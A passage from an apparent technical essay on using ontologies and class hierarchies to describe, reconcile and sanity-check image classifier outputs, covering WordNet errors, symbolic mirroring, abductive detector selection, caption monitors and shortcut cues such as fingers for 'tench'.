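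A missing general class is harder to notice. If the author of the six-label ontology had left out "dog", beagle and husky would unify as "animal". The program would still report success, and the description would be true but less specific than it could have been.

One remedy for a missing entry is to use the entry of a broader class. *HOLMES* (Dibitonto, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) describes objects by their parts, which it looks up in existing resources. If a resource has no entry for a class, *HOLMES* moves up WordNet to the first broader class that has one, so a seagull gets the parts of a bird. This is usually better than nothing, but it loses whatever is special about the class, such as an Arabian camel's hump if the camel gets the parts of a generic hoofed animal.

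Making a hierarchy more consistent can also create gaps in its coverage. In *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition*, Park, Wang and Yu (2025) reorganized ImageNet's classes into three consistent levels, which left only 505 of the 1,000 classes. Two different ImageNet labels drawn at random have about a one in four chance of both being in the new hierarchy.

### Wrong and inconsistent links

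WordNet lists the indigo bunting, a North American songbird, as a kind of finch. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, corrected this by moving it to the cardinal family. Suppose one network correctly labels a photograph of an indigo bunting and another labels it "house finch". With the original link, the unified description is "finch", which is false even though one label was right. With the corrected link, it is "oscine", a group of songbirds that includes both families. The climbing rule has the same weakness, because the ancestors of a true label are guaranteed to be true only if every link above it is correct.

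Another fault is that WordNet puts "tusker" directly under "mammal", although Tan and colleagues treat it as a colloquial word for an elephant. "African elephant" is several levels further down, under "placental" and "elephant". Two networks that output "tusker" and "African elephant" for the same animal would therefore get the description "mammal". By LCA distance, calling an African elephant a tusker is also a slightly worse mistake than calling it a hamster. The distance from "African elephant" to "tusker" is $\log_2 218 = 7.77$, while the distance to "hamster" is $\log_2 212 = 7.73$ because elephants and hamsters are both placental mammals.

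WordNet also lists "instrument" and "musical instrument" side by side under "device", although a musical instrument is a kind of instrument. A test that treats them as alternatives could mark a classifier wrong for answering "instrument" when the picture shows a violin. Tan and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to find such faults, and checked its corrections to the biological links against taxonomies on Wikipedia. There is no comparable authority on how to classify household objects.

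Some inconsistencies aren't errors, because a class can belong to more than one category. Park and colleagues found that 30% of ImageNet's classes, including "minivan", have several valid paths to the root. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) found 49 ImageNet classes that WordNet puts under both "covering" and "commodity". A bow tie is both, so it can share more than one lowest common ancestor with another label.

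### Levels that are too coarse or too fine

WordNet's paths from the root to ImageNet's classes have between 5 and 19 levels, and concepts at the same depth can differ greatly in breadth. Park and colleagues give the example of "teddy" and "conveyance". A rule such as "go up three levels" would therefore produce very precise descriptions for some labels and almost uninformative ones for others.

Measuring specificity by the number of labels avoids this problem, but makes the score depend on how finely the label list divides each category. "Dog" covers more than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so its specificity is below 0.33. "Domestic cat" covers only five, so its specificity is 0.77. Most people would consider the two about equally specific. If researchers required a minimum of 0.4, they would accept "domestic cat" and reject "dog" only because the list contains so many dog breeds.

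When the ontology lacks an intermediate level, the description skips to a more general concept. At a threshold of 0.8, the climbing rule describes the husky photograph as "animal", but without that level it would describe it as "thing". Extra levels do less harm, although they can produce words that few users know, such as "oscine". Park and colleagues organized their version around 20 "basic" categories, such as dog and vehicle, which psychology research describes as the most natural and visually distinctive. They also removed paths on which each concept has only one child, because moving up such a path makes the description sound more general even though it still covers the same labels.

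### Word meanings and appearances

WordNet would be poorly suited to describing images even if it had no mistakes. Santurkar and colleagues point out that it is a hierarchy of word meanings, and that it groups umbrellas and roofs as "coverings" although they look quite different. Running shoes, shower curtains and football helmets are also coverings. "Covering" describes all of them correctly, but it is hard to see what visible feature a network could use to recognize coverings in general.

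Santurkar and colleagues edited the WordNet hierarchy by hand, deleting concepts like "covering" and putting "dog" on the same level as "cat" and "flower". To test the edited version, they showed each participant 20 pictures from each of two unnamed groups and asked them to sort new pictures into those groups. People were more accurate with the edited groups than with groups from WordNet, even when the new pictures came from the same ImageNet classes as the examples. The WordNet groups came from other researchers' clustering algorithm, which may explain some of the difference.

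The edited hierarchy has oddities of its own, such as listing knee pads as footwear. When Shi and colleagues replaced WordNet with hierarchies computed from networks' features, they found that a more visual hierarchy isn't always more useful. *Building a visual semantics aware object hierarchy* (2022) constructs its hierarchy without words, giving each concept all of its parent's visual features plus some that set it apart. However, the more strictly a hierarchy follows appearances, the less likely its groups are to have familiar names.

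### Lists of parts from existing resources

Writing an ontology by hand lets the author choose its relations, but it takes a lot of work for limited coverage. Existing resources reduce that work. HOLMES uses them to explain a label such as "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse, in four steps:

1. Look up the visible parts of a sorrel, such as its head, legs and tail.
2. Collect pictures of each part, either by searching the web for phrases like "sorrel head" or by cropping photographs in which people have marked the parts.
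3. Train a small classifier to recognize the parts from the original network's features, much like a mapping network.
4. Locate each part in the photograph, cover that region in grey, and measure how far the network's score for "sorrel" falls.

For the VGG16 network, covering one part of an object in an ImageNet photograph reduced the score by 42% on average, and covering the most important part reduced it by 73%. This is evidence about what affects the network's output, which a list of ancestors can't provide. But every mask covers about 17% of the picture, whatever the size of the part, and a mask for the legs may include some of the grass, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the named part.

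The method also loses a lot of coverage. Dibitonto and colleagues applied it to 81 ImageNet classes, all medium or large animals and objects, because searches for parts of small ones tend to return the whole animal or object. The part classifiers became less accurate as the number of parts grew, and the masks for neighbouring parts, such as legs and hooves, could be almost identical.

A list of parts can leave out an important feature. The zebra's list, for example, is the same as the sorrel's (head, tail, legs, feet, hooves and fur) and doesn't include stripes. Covering the most important part reduced the zebra score by only 23% on average, the smallest drop for any class, compared with 95% for Persian cats. The stripes are probably the reason, since they run over the whole body and most remain visible when one part is covered.

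### Hierarchies extracted from a model

Another approach is to derive the hierarchy from the network itself. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, did this for CLIP, which turns both images and text into vectors. For each of ten labels, such as cat, truck and frog, they converted a phrase like "a photo of a cat" into a vector. A clustering program repeatedly merged the closest groups, and the average of each group's vectors became a parent in the hierarchy. Each parent was named after the closest concept among candidates from ConceptNet, a large hand-built and crowdsourced knowledge base.

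To test a hierarchy, they classified images by starting at the root and moving to the closest child at each step. They compared this with choosing the closest of the ten labels directly. They also tested outside knowledge by adding parents' names to each label, as in "animal, pet, cat". The names came from WordNet or the language model GPT-4. The table shows the accuracy of three versions of CLIP:

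| Version | Labels directly | Extracted hierarchy | WordNet names added | GPT-4 names added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ViT-B-32 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| ViT-L-14 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Keser and colleagues take the large drops to mean that CLIP's knowledge is inconsistent with parts of the outside ontologies. That may be right, but both sets of names belong to the same tree, so the difference between 0.40 and 0.53 must come from the wording. Labels with technical parents, such as "non-mammalian vertebrate", did especially badly. Captions rarely contain such phrases, and CLIP might have done just as badly with irrelevant technical words.

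The small losses in the third column are encouraging, but two methods with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. The losses also depend on the settings. When the prompt was the bare label instead of "a photo of a...", accuracy fell to 0.46 with ResNet-50's extracted hierarchy but was still 0.70 when labels were chosen directly. One poor hierarchy first separated vehicles from everything else and then split on whether the object was "meat". It is unclear how much of this comes from CLIP and how much from the clustering, which produces a hierarchy even from random vectors.

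### Hierarchies written by language models

Language models can produce an ontology far faster than a person can. Each one in *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) cost less than a dollar to generate, but the quality depends on the domain. Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the name of a species or object and asked it to choose the right ancestor from four options at each level. It got every level right for 99% of bird species but only 42% of ImageNet's artifacts. Biologists have an agreed taxonomy that appears in many texts, while artifacts have no such standard. The 42% therefore measures agreement with an edited WordNet, and some "wrong" answers may be reasonable.

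WordNet mostly lacks relations other than "kind of" links, and these are harder to find. *OntoLearner* (2026) reports F1 scores of about 70 to 75% for finding "kind of" links, but only 15 to 18% for other relations. The models tested included Qwen3-8B and Mistral-24B, which are small by current standards, so the strongest models may do better.

The three faults found in WordNet also appear in generated ontologies. *TaxoBench* (2026) examined 1,000 generated hierarchies of research topics and found missing branches, broad concepts filed under narrow ones, and too little detail. In *Specific Domain Ontology Construction Using Large Language Models* (2026), specialists found uneven levels of detail and some incoherent relations, and the study advises against using such ontologies without revision. Less than 2% of the elements in the ontologies from *OntoExtend* (2026) were unnecessary, compared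 with about 30% in earlier work, but engineers who reviewed the ontologies still found overly specific names and, with one model, redefined classes and relations attached to the wrong classes. According to *CQ4OE* (2026), automatic scores can miss such problems because many compare only words or rough structure.

A generated ontology may also add little to the data the language model was given. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, a language model wrote three ontologies from a masked summary of UniProt, a protein database. On a scale from 0 to 1, their rules about which classes each relation can connect had an overlap of 0.93 with rules derived directly from the data, but only 0.21 to 0.22 with an expert-curated ontology. The masking may have kept the model from using what it had learned about proteins. The three ontologies also differed widely in how many pairs of classes they declared mutually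 exclusive (73, 759 and 77), so a reasoner could find a contradiction using one ontology and none using another.

### Two different questions

An expert's ontology records what is true of huskies and sleds, while one derived from a network records which things the network treats as similar. Suppose a network groups huskies with dog sleds because both usually appear in snow. A class of "snowy things" that included every husky would be a mistake in the expert's ontology, but in the derived one it would be evidence of how the network groups things, and correcting it would remove that evidence. The class would still give a false description of a husky asleep on a sofa.

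Keser and colleagues give a similar example with frogs, cats, dogs and horses, which a network could group by biology or by their usual background. The background grouping is recognizable as a problem only when compared with the biological one. A hierarchy derived from the network can't by itself show where the network is wrong about animals.

The hierarchy that works best for a task may not be the one that best matches a model's representations. In *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies* (2026), hierarchies revised by a language model led to more accurate text classification than the human-curated originals, but their structure was harder to recover from the classifier's vectors. Even a close match wouldn't show that a network uses the hierarchy's groups to decide. That is one reason to build an ontology from interventions, as a method called OCCAM does.

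## Using descriptions when no correct answer is available

Without correct answers, a program can still check for conflicts between classifiers, or between a label and general knowledge. An ontology can help with both checks, and it can supply a safer description when the program finds a conflict.

### A plan for any primate

Martie and colleagues give an example with Graphplan, a program that searches for a series of actions leading from known facts to a goal. The goal is for a primate to fetch a typewriter. At one location, ResNet outputs "orangutan" and AlexNet outputs "langur", a leaf-eating monkey. At another, both output "typewriter". The converge algorithm joins the two animal labels into "primate", and Graphplan finds a two-step plan to go to the typewriter and then grab it.

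The animal is in fact an orangutan. A system with only AlexNet would start from "langur", and its reasoner would derive everything that the ontology records about langurs, including that they are herbivores. The system might then carry out a feeding plan meant for langurs, which could harm an orangutan because orangutans are omnivores. With both classifiers, the system keeps only what follows from both labels. Writing $D(l)$ for the descriptions that follow from label $l$:

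$$D(\text{orangutan}) = \{\text{orangutan, omnivore, primate, animal}\}$$
$$D(\text{langur}) = \{\text{langur, herbivore, primate, animal}\}$$
$$D(\text{orangutan}) \cap D(\text{langur}) = \{\text{primate, animal}\}$$

Neither "langur" nor "herbivore" is left, so the feeding plan doesn't start. But the system also can't use a feeding plan for orangutans, even though ResNet had the right label.

The last part of the example is less convincing. After the plan has run, ResNet outputs "typewriter" and AlexNet outputs "spider monkey". The ontology supplies the relation "spider monkey has typewriter", and the system infers that a primate has the typewriter. But the classifiers could output the same two labels after the first step, when the animal has reached the typewriter but has not yet picked it up, and the system would report success too early.

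### When both classifiers make the same mistake

Suppose the orangutan is half hidden by leaves and both networks output "langur". The ontology has no disagreement to resolve, so nothing stops the feeding plan from going ahead. A designer who treats agreement as confirmation would become more confident in the plan.

Two wrong labels can produce a false description even if they aren't identical. If one network labels an orangutan "langur" and the other labels it "colobus", a detailed ontology might return "leaf-eating monkey", because both labels name leaf-eating monkeys. That is false of an orangutan, and a feeding plan for leaf-eaters would go ahead. The shared description must also cover the animal that is really there. If the ontology is correct, one right label guarantees this. If both labels are wrong, it depends on whether they are wrong in different ways.

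AlexNet and SqueezeNet gave the same wrong label to at least 8% of the photographs in Martie and colleagues' study, if those photographs were typical of ImageNet.

Language models have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 of them on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so replacing AlexNet with a better network might help less than hoped. An ImageNet classifier has 999 possible wrong labels instead of a handful, which probably makes identical errors less common, but classifiers would still make some of the same errors between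 similar labels like "langur" and "colobus".

Another photograph may not expose an error that many models share. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) altered images that a model had got wrong and checked whether the model gave the same answer again. In one of two domains, the model repeated its answer 61% of the time when at least three quarters of the models from other families had also given that answer, and 27% when at most a quarter had. The study counted errors by the images' original labels, so some of the repeated answers may have been right.

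The output scores can sometimes help when the top labels can't. If both networks rank "langur" first but give "orangutan" a substantial score, the climbing rule would move up to a broader concept even though their top labels agree.

### Checking a caption against common sense

A hand-written rule can catch some mistakes that all the classifiers share, because the rule doesn't come from the classifiers. Gilpin (2020) describes a "reasonableness monitor" for image captions that dates from 2018. Given the caption "a mailbox crosses the street", it works as follows:

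1. A parser picks out the actor (mailbox), the verb (crosses), the object (the street) and any context.
2. The program matches the verb to one of a few basic physical acts, such as moving, grasping or eating. It chooses the act whose anchor word is the fewest "is a" links away from the verb in ConceptNet.
3. It uses ConceptNet again to sort the actor and the object into broad categories, such as person, animal, vehicle or object.
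4. It checks a table of which categories can perform or undergo each act. Animals and vehicles can move by themselves but a mailbox can't, so the monitor rejects the caption and gives this as the reason.

Context can change whether a caption is reasonable. If the caption ends with "in a hurricane", the program changes the act from moving to propelling. A hurricane can propel a mailbox, so the caption becomes reasonable.

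In *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, Gilpin and Kagal (2019) rewrote the monitor to accept rules for other domains. The new version judged 82 of 100 captions correctly, where guessing would get about half. It also judged all 24 driving cases correctly. These cases covered every combination of four traffic light states, three motions, and a pedestrian or none, so the perfect score mainly shows that the rules were written properly. One hundred people rated how convincing the monitor's explanations were, and the average was 3.94 out of 5.

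Gilpin wrote the 100 captions for the test rather than using a captioning system. *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems* (Gilpin, 2019) notes that checking whether a caption accurately describes its photograph would be much harder than checking whether it is reasonable. The monitor doesn't use the photograph, so "a langur eats leaves" passes even if the picture shows an orangutan. A true caption can also fail, such as one describing a mailbox sliding across an icy street. The monitor is therefore useful for catching absurd errors, but not plausible ones like mistaking an orangutan for a langur.

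### Suspicious regions on a map

One can train a network on correct examples instead of writing rules for what is reasonable. Alirezaie, Längkvist and colleagues did this for satellite images of central Stockholm in *A Symbolic Approach for Explaining Errors in Image Classification Tasks*. One network labels every pixel as vegetation, road, building, water or railroad. A second network, which has learned to reproduce correct maps of this kind, takes the first network's map $x$ and returns $\hat{x}$. A large error $(x - \hat{x})^2$ marks a region that doesn't fit the usual layout of a city. This step needs correct maps for training but not for the new image.

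An ontology then helps to explain the suspicious regions. Of the 100 most suspicious, 89 touched a building. A reasoner searched the ontology for things that touch buildings and returned "shadow", which suggests that the classifier had mislabelled dark shadows as water or railroads. The example images fit this explanation well. But Alirezaie and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 regions were mislabelled, or how often correctly labelled regions touch a building, which must be common in a city centre. They also leave correcting the labels to future work, which would take more than knowing that a region is in shadow, since the ground there could be road or grass.

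### Deciding which detectors to believe

Leiva and colleagues also choose among the conflicting labels. They use a form of abduction, reasoning from observations to the explanation that best accounts for them. Here the observations are the labels that several detectors give to objects in an image, and the explanation is a list of which detectors to believe about which classes.

Let $f_i(\omega) = c$ mean that detector $i$ gives object $\omega$ the label $c$. The program uses three kinds of rule:

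$$\text{error}(i,c,\omega) \leftarrow f_i(\omega) = c \,\wedge\, \text{cue}(\omega)$$
$$\text{assign}(c,\omega) \leftarrow f_i(\omega) = c \,\wedge\, \text{accept}(i,c) \,\wedge\, \neg\text{error}(i,c,\omega)$$
$$\neg\text{assign}(c',\omega) \leftarrow \text{assign}(c,\omega)$$

Each detector has its own learned error rules, which flag a label when a warning sign (the cue) is present, such as a "pedestrian" box of an unusual size. The second rule assigns the accepted labels that no error rule has flagged, and the third is the constraint against conflicting labels.

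The program then searches for a set of acceptances $H$ that solves

$$\max_H \; \text{Pred}(H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Inc}(H) \le \delta$$

where $\text{Pred}(H)$ is the number of labels assigned, $\text{Inc}(H)$ is the rate of conflicts among them, and $\delta$ is the highest rate allowed. Without the maximization, the program could avoid every conflict by accepting nothing, much as a classifier can avoid every error by answering "entity".

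Here is an invented case with three objects and two detectors. The program doesn't know the true labels.

| Object | True label | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vehicle | vehicle | pedestrian (flagged) |
| 2 | pedestrian | no detection | pedestrian |
| 3 | vehicle | vehicle | nature |

An error rule has flagged B's label for object 1 because the box is too large for a pedestrian. These are the main options, with the conflict rate taken as conflicts divided by labels:

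| Decision | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Labels | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | vehicle | pedestrian | vehicle, nature | 4 | 0.25 |
| Reject B's "nature" | vehicle | pedestrian | vehicle | 3 | 0 |
| Reject A's "vehicle" | none | pedestrian | nature | 2 | 0 |

With $\delta = 0.1$, accepting everything would break the limit, so the program rejects B's "nature", which keeps the most labels. All three objects then get the right label. With $\delta = 0.3$, the program accepts everything, and a tie-breaker gives object 3 whichever label its detector was more confident about.

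Without the error rule, B's "pedestrian" would conflict with A's "vehicle" on object 1, and the best solution at $\delta = 0.1$ would be to reject A's "vehicle". The resulting labels would be "pedestrian", "pedestrian" and "nature", which are wrong for objects 1 and 3. The method also has a weakness, because it maximizes the number of labels without directly measuring whether they are true. If object 3 were a tree, the program would still label it "vehicle".

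### Results on simulated aerial images

The test images are simulated aerial views of a city. Leiva and colleagues trained six detectors, one each for rain, snow, fog, dust, falling maple leaves and clear conditions, and ran all six on 15 test sets with mixed conditions. The exact version of the search produced the 16.6% relative gain in accuracy mentioned earlier and a 13.6% relative gain in F1. Average accuracy rose from about 0.27 to 0.32, so most of the errors remained. Accuracy here is calculated from the same counts as F1, so the two gains are not separate evidence.

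The exact search was best or joint best on every set, but the experiment used correct answers in ways that a deployed system couldn't. The program compared detections with the true boxes to decide which detections referred to the same object. Leiva and colleagues also tried many values of $\delta$, apparently on the test sets themselves, and found that those between 0.1 and 0.3 worked best. A user without labelled images would have to match the boxes some other way and choose $\delta$ in advance.

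### The August 2026 follow-up

In the follow-up, Leiva and colleagues replaced the hand-written warning signs with a measure learned from each detector's internal activity. For each detector and class, a program sorts the activity for training examples into three clusters and records their centres, giving 12 centres per detector for the four classes. A small classifier uses a new detection's distances to these centres to estimate the probability that its label is wrong. On average, 74% of the labels it flags are wrong, but it flags only 19% of all wrong labels.

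The new study also used newer detectors and a stronger form of voting, in which the most common label wins among the detectors that found the object:

| Average F1 over 15 test sets | Best single detector | Voting | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Attack on 90% of objects | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

On ordinary images, the elaborate search does no better than voting. In the earlier study, majority voting did much worse than the best single detector, so the method's advantage over voting in that study probably came at least partly from being compared with a weak form of voting.

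The attack tests shared errors directly by picking three of the six detectors for each attacked object and making them output the same wrong label. Abduction loses about a third of its F1 score, while voting loses nearly half. This is encouraging, but the attack seems to replace only the labels and leave the internal activity unchanged. An attacked detection of a vehicle would then have the label "pedestrian" and the activity of a vehicle, which is the mismatch that the error rules check for. When a network mistakes an orangutan for a langur without being attacked, its activity may also look like that for a langur, and the rules would have much less evidence of an error.

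Another experiment combined a detector for colour images with one for infrared images, and their labels conflicted at a rate of only 0.0002. Abduction and voting both had an F1 of 0.672, slightly below the infrared detector alone at 0.680. About 13% of the infrared detector's detections were false, even though the two detectors almost never disagreed.

### Retreating to a broader concept or choosing a label

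When labels conflict, symbolic mirroring uses a broader concept, while abduction chooses which specific labels to keep. Using a broader concept makes sense when every candidate label may be wrong and the task needs only that concept. For example, any primate can fetch the typewriter, so the system doesn't need to identify the species. Symbolic mirroring also requires only an ontology and two labels, not a record of past errors.

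Choosing one label is better when the task depends on the specific label and at least one detector usually gets it right. For example, "primate" isn't specific enough to decide what to feed an orangutan. Choosing is also better when the labels have no useful common ancestor. If a car's detectors disagree between "pedestrian" and "vehicle", the description "physical object" provides very little information.

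The cost of a mistake matters too. Suppose acting correctly on a specific label is worth 1, acting correctly on the broader concept is worth $g$, and acting on a false description costs $c$. If the chosen label is right with probability $p$ and the broader concept with probability $q$, choosing has the higher expected value when

$$p > \frac{q\,(g + c)}{1 + c}$$

With $g = 0.4$ and $q = 0.95$, choosing is worthwhile if $p$ is above about 0.67 when the penalty for a mistake is 1, or above about 0.90 when the penalty is 10. A system in use can't measure $p$ and $q$ directly, so it has to rely on estimates from earlier labelled images, which may not resemble the new ones.

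A system could also combine the two responses by first discarding the labels that its error rules flag, then using a common ancestor if the remaining labels conflict. Leiva and colleagues' tie-breaker instead picks the label with the highest confidence, which is reasonable for counting vehicles but riskier for a feeding plan.

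## Does the description report the network's knowledge or the ontology's?

For the feeding plan, "primate" only had to be true of the animal. A developer who wants to know what ResNet has learned needs a description that is also true of ResNet. Martie and colleagues think symbolic mirroring can provide one. People accepted descriptions built from wrong labels, and the researchers take this to imply that the method describes "the knowledge encoded in classifiers themselves".

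### The argument in four steps

Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Two networks give a photograph different labels, and the ontology has a concept that covers both.
2. People find that concept true of the photograph.
3. The best explanation is that the networks hold the information that the concept expresses.
4. So the description reveals what the networks have learned.

Anyone can check step 1 by running the program, but it concerns only the two labels and the ontology. Step 2 relies on the survey, in which people accepted 87% of the descriptions, though at least one label was probably right for many of them. Step 3 is the most difficult to support because it is an inference to the best explanation, and there is an obvious alternative explanation. Networks confuse things that look alike, and these often belong to the same class. If that is a sufficient explanation, the networks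 need no information about the class itself.

Step 4 has a problem of its own, because "hold the information" can mean at least three things.

### Three senses of "encoded"

Take the concept "mammal" and the activations in some layer of ResNet.

| Sense | Test | What else can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the activity | The activations differ between mammals and other things | The photograph's own pixels |
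| Readable | A small trained classifier can tell mammals from other things using the activations | Sometimes an untrained network |
| Used in the decision | Removing the information changes the output | A cue that accompanies mammals, such as grass, if the edit removes it too |

Presence is a very weak condition. Let $M$ stand for whether the photograph shows a mammal, $x$ for the pixels and $h$ for the activations. Since the network computes $h$ from $x$ alone, the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, satisfies

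$$I(M; h) \le I(M; x)$$

If presence were enough, the camera would know about mammals too, and would know at least as much as the network.

Readability is more demanding, and mapping networks test for it. But it depends on the reader as well as the network, because a more powerful reader can extract more. When people ask what a network has learned, most of them probably have use in mind. Freiesleben also makes use a condition for representing a concept.

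Symbolic mirroring tests none of the three, because it uses no activations. It has to infer them from two words.

### Systems with the same labels get the same description

Let $\ell_1(x)$ and $\ell_2(x)$ be the two networks' labels for photograph $x$. The unified description is a function of those labels and nothing else:

$$D(x) = \text{Converge}\big(\ell_1(x), \ell_2(x)\big)$$

If we replaced each network with a lookup table containing only the file names of the study's 950 photographs and the labels the network gave them, the tables would produce the same descriptions, and people would accept the same 87% of them.

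A defender can answer that somebody had to copy the tables from the networks, and that a table has no label for a new photograph. This is fair, because any explanation of where the labels came from has to include the networks.

A system that does work on new photographs might have 1,000 separately trained detectors, one per label, that share nothing with each other. The ox detector responds to horns and heavy flanks, the fox detector to pale fur and pointed ears, and the system outputs the label of whichever detector responds most. It will also tend to mistake animals for other animals, because animals look more like each other than like sofas. The ontology will again return "mammal", although no part of the system responds to mammals in general.

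Suppose, to use invented numbers, that descriptions would be true 87% of the time if the network had a general mammal representation and 80% of the time if it had a bank of separate detectors. One true description would then be weak evidence for the mammal representation. It would multiply the odds by 0.87/0.80, or about 1.09, raising a probability of 50% to about 52%. A long run of descriptions could be stronger evidence, but only if we knew both percentages, and nobody has measured the one for separate detectors.

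In the description "ox help farm with plow", the relation "help farm with" came from the ontology's author, because the networks' training labels contained no relations. If the author had typed "is afraid of" instead, the program would have returned "ox is afraid of plow" for the same photograph. ResNet may well have learned that oxen and plows appear together, if enough training photographs show both. A researcher could test this by editing the ox out of such photographs and checking whether the score for "plow" falls.

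### Cues that no ontology of the labels mentions

A tench is a large freshwater fish and one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Brendel and Bethge (2019) found in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* that their networks often recognized it by fingers in front of a greenish background. People who catch a tench like to hold it up for the camera, so fingers are a strong clue to the label.

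They could see this because of how they built the network, which they call BagNet. It computes evidence for every label from each small patch of the photograph separately, then averages over the $P$ patches:

$$z_k = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} e_k(\text{patch}_i)$$

Since the raw score is a plain average, each patch's contribution is known exactly. The correct label was among BagNet's top five for 87.6% of images with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and for 80.5% with patches of 17 by 17 pixels, which is about the same as AlexNet.

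BagNets relied on odd cues for several other labels. They identified book jackets mainly by the text on them, and so confused the jackets with T-shirts and websites. The networks identified grooms by the place where a suit meets a neck. They labeled one photograph of a cleaver "granny smith" because the edges of some sliced cucumber looked like an apple.

Most of the evidence was more sensible than this. It lay around the outlines of objects and on animals' eyes and legs, and the forest behind a deer contributed almost nothing. BagNets aren't standard networks, but their raw scores correlate at up to 0.88 with those of VGG-16, a standard network. Covering the patches that contribute most to a BagNet's scores also lowers the scores of standard networks, though less for the deeper ones.

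An ontology of ImageNet's labels would put "tench" under "fish" and wouldn't mention fingers. Suppose an angler holds up a trout, and one network outputs "tench" while another outputs "coho", a kind of salmon. The unified description is "fish". That description is true and people would accept it, but both networks might have based their outputs on the angler's hand.

Later studies describe similar cases. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) notes that images in several of ImageNet's sports classes often include people, and that the model often infers the class from the rest of the picture instead of the object. In *UNBOX* (2026), the network relied mainly on outdoor sports scenery for "baseball player", and more on background vegetation than on the flower's shape for "daisy". The agricultural networks could often classify patches that contained little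 but background. Freiesleben repeats the well-known example of a network that tells huskies from wolves by snow in the background. An ontology would describe both labels as "canine".

These cues also show why the three senses of "encoded" need separating. In ImageNet's tench photographs, a network that detects fingers against a green background carries information about fish, and a mapping network trained on similar photographs could extract it. Only a test of what the classifier uses can show whether the fish itself affects its output.

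### Right species, wrong family

An ImageNet classifier has no "fish" label, so we can't ask it whether a tench is a fish. We can ask vision-language models, because they answer questions about pictures in words. Tan and colleagues gave them about a million four-choice questions covering each level of a taxonomy, with wrong options chosen to be confusing. The table shows how often models got the most specific level right and how often they got every level right. The last column is calculated from the other two.

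| Model | Pictures | Species right | Every level right | Share of right species with a mistake higher up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | animals | 63.8% | 43.0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | plants | 63.0% | 35.5% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | birds | 87.3% | 82.0% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | plants | 55.0% | 32.8% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | plants | 41.6% | 17.7% | 58% |
| BioCLIP 2 | plants | 95.3% | 37.9% | 60% |

Lucky guesses account for some of the gap between the two scores. If a model either recognizes the species or guesses among four options, a score of 55% means it recognized 40% and guessed another 15% correctly. A lucky guess at the species doesn't help the model name the family. So luck could explain up to 15 of the 22 points between the scores for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and up to 12 of 27 for GPT-4o on plants. For BioCLIP 2, a specialist model that matches pictures to biological names, luck could explain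 less than two of 57 points, so guessing can't be the main explanation there.

In *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning*, Li, Zheng and Ling (2026) describe a model that correctly identified a shrub as a toyon but got its order, family and genus wrong. They excluded Tan and colleagues' ImageNet questions because the options overlap. One question about a desktop computer offered "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment", and counted only "machine" as correct. The table above leaves out the ImageNet questions for the same reason.

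Training can fix much of the problem. Li and colleagues trained the 7B model on plants to reason from the broadest level down, identify the species, and then answer each question with that species in mind. The share of correct species identifications that came with a mistake at a broader level fell from 58% to 15% for plants. For animals, which weren't in the training data, it fell from 53% to 28%. In a related experiment on plants whose species a trained model had identified correctly, the model listed the whole hierarchy correctly for 79% of them from the picture alone, and for 99.5% when the prompt also gave the species. It could evidently produce the right hierarchy for a species name, but didn't always do so when it had to supply the name itself.

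Tan and colleagues found a similar gap between what can be read from a model's activations and what the model uses to answer. Simple linear classifiers trained on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B recovered the levels of the taxonomy much more consistently than the model's own answers did. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven language models with versions that had also been trained on images. Six of the seven image-trained versions did better on text questions that require knowing, for example, that a dog is an animal. But in most pairs, the two models did about equally well when asked directly whether a cat is an animal, and their internal arrangements of concepts were nearly identical. The extra training seems to have improved how the models use knowledge they already had.

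In *Learning Taxonomic Trees with Hierarchical Representation Regularization for Large Multimodal Models*, He, Tan and Peng (2026) largely blame the training objective, which rewards predicting the next word and includes nothing about the taxonomy.

Models usually identify broad groups more accurately than species, partly because there are fewer broad groups to guess from. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* tested 18 open models in November 2026 and found that accuracy fell from 0.72 for the phylum to 0.12 for the scientific name. The small models in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) were right about the order 77–80% of the time and about the species 37–44% of the time. These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' results, although they seem to conflict, because a model could get 72% of phyla and 12% of names right and still get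 the phylum wrong for a quarter of the organisms it named correctly.

Newer models may be more consistent than GPT-4o, which is now old, but one system that outputs a correct name without the knowledge the name implies is enough for the argument against step 3. ResNet's label "ox" is even weaker evidence that it has learned anything about mammals, because ResNet was trained only to sort images into 1,000 numbered classes, whereas vision-language models were also trained on text about taxonomy.

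### Two replies

A defender of symbolic mirroring can point out that networks' errors cluster by meaning, following WordNet's groups. LCA distance would make little sense as a measure if they didn't. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* reports that Deng and colleagues had seen the same pattern in several other classifiers and concluded that visual categories are naturally hierarchical.

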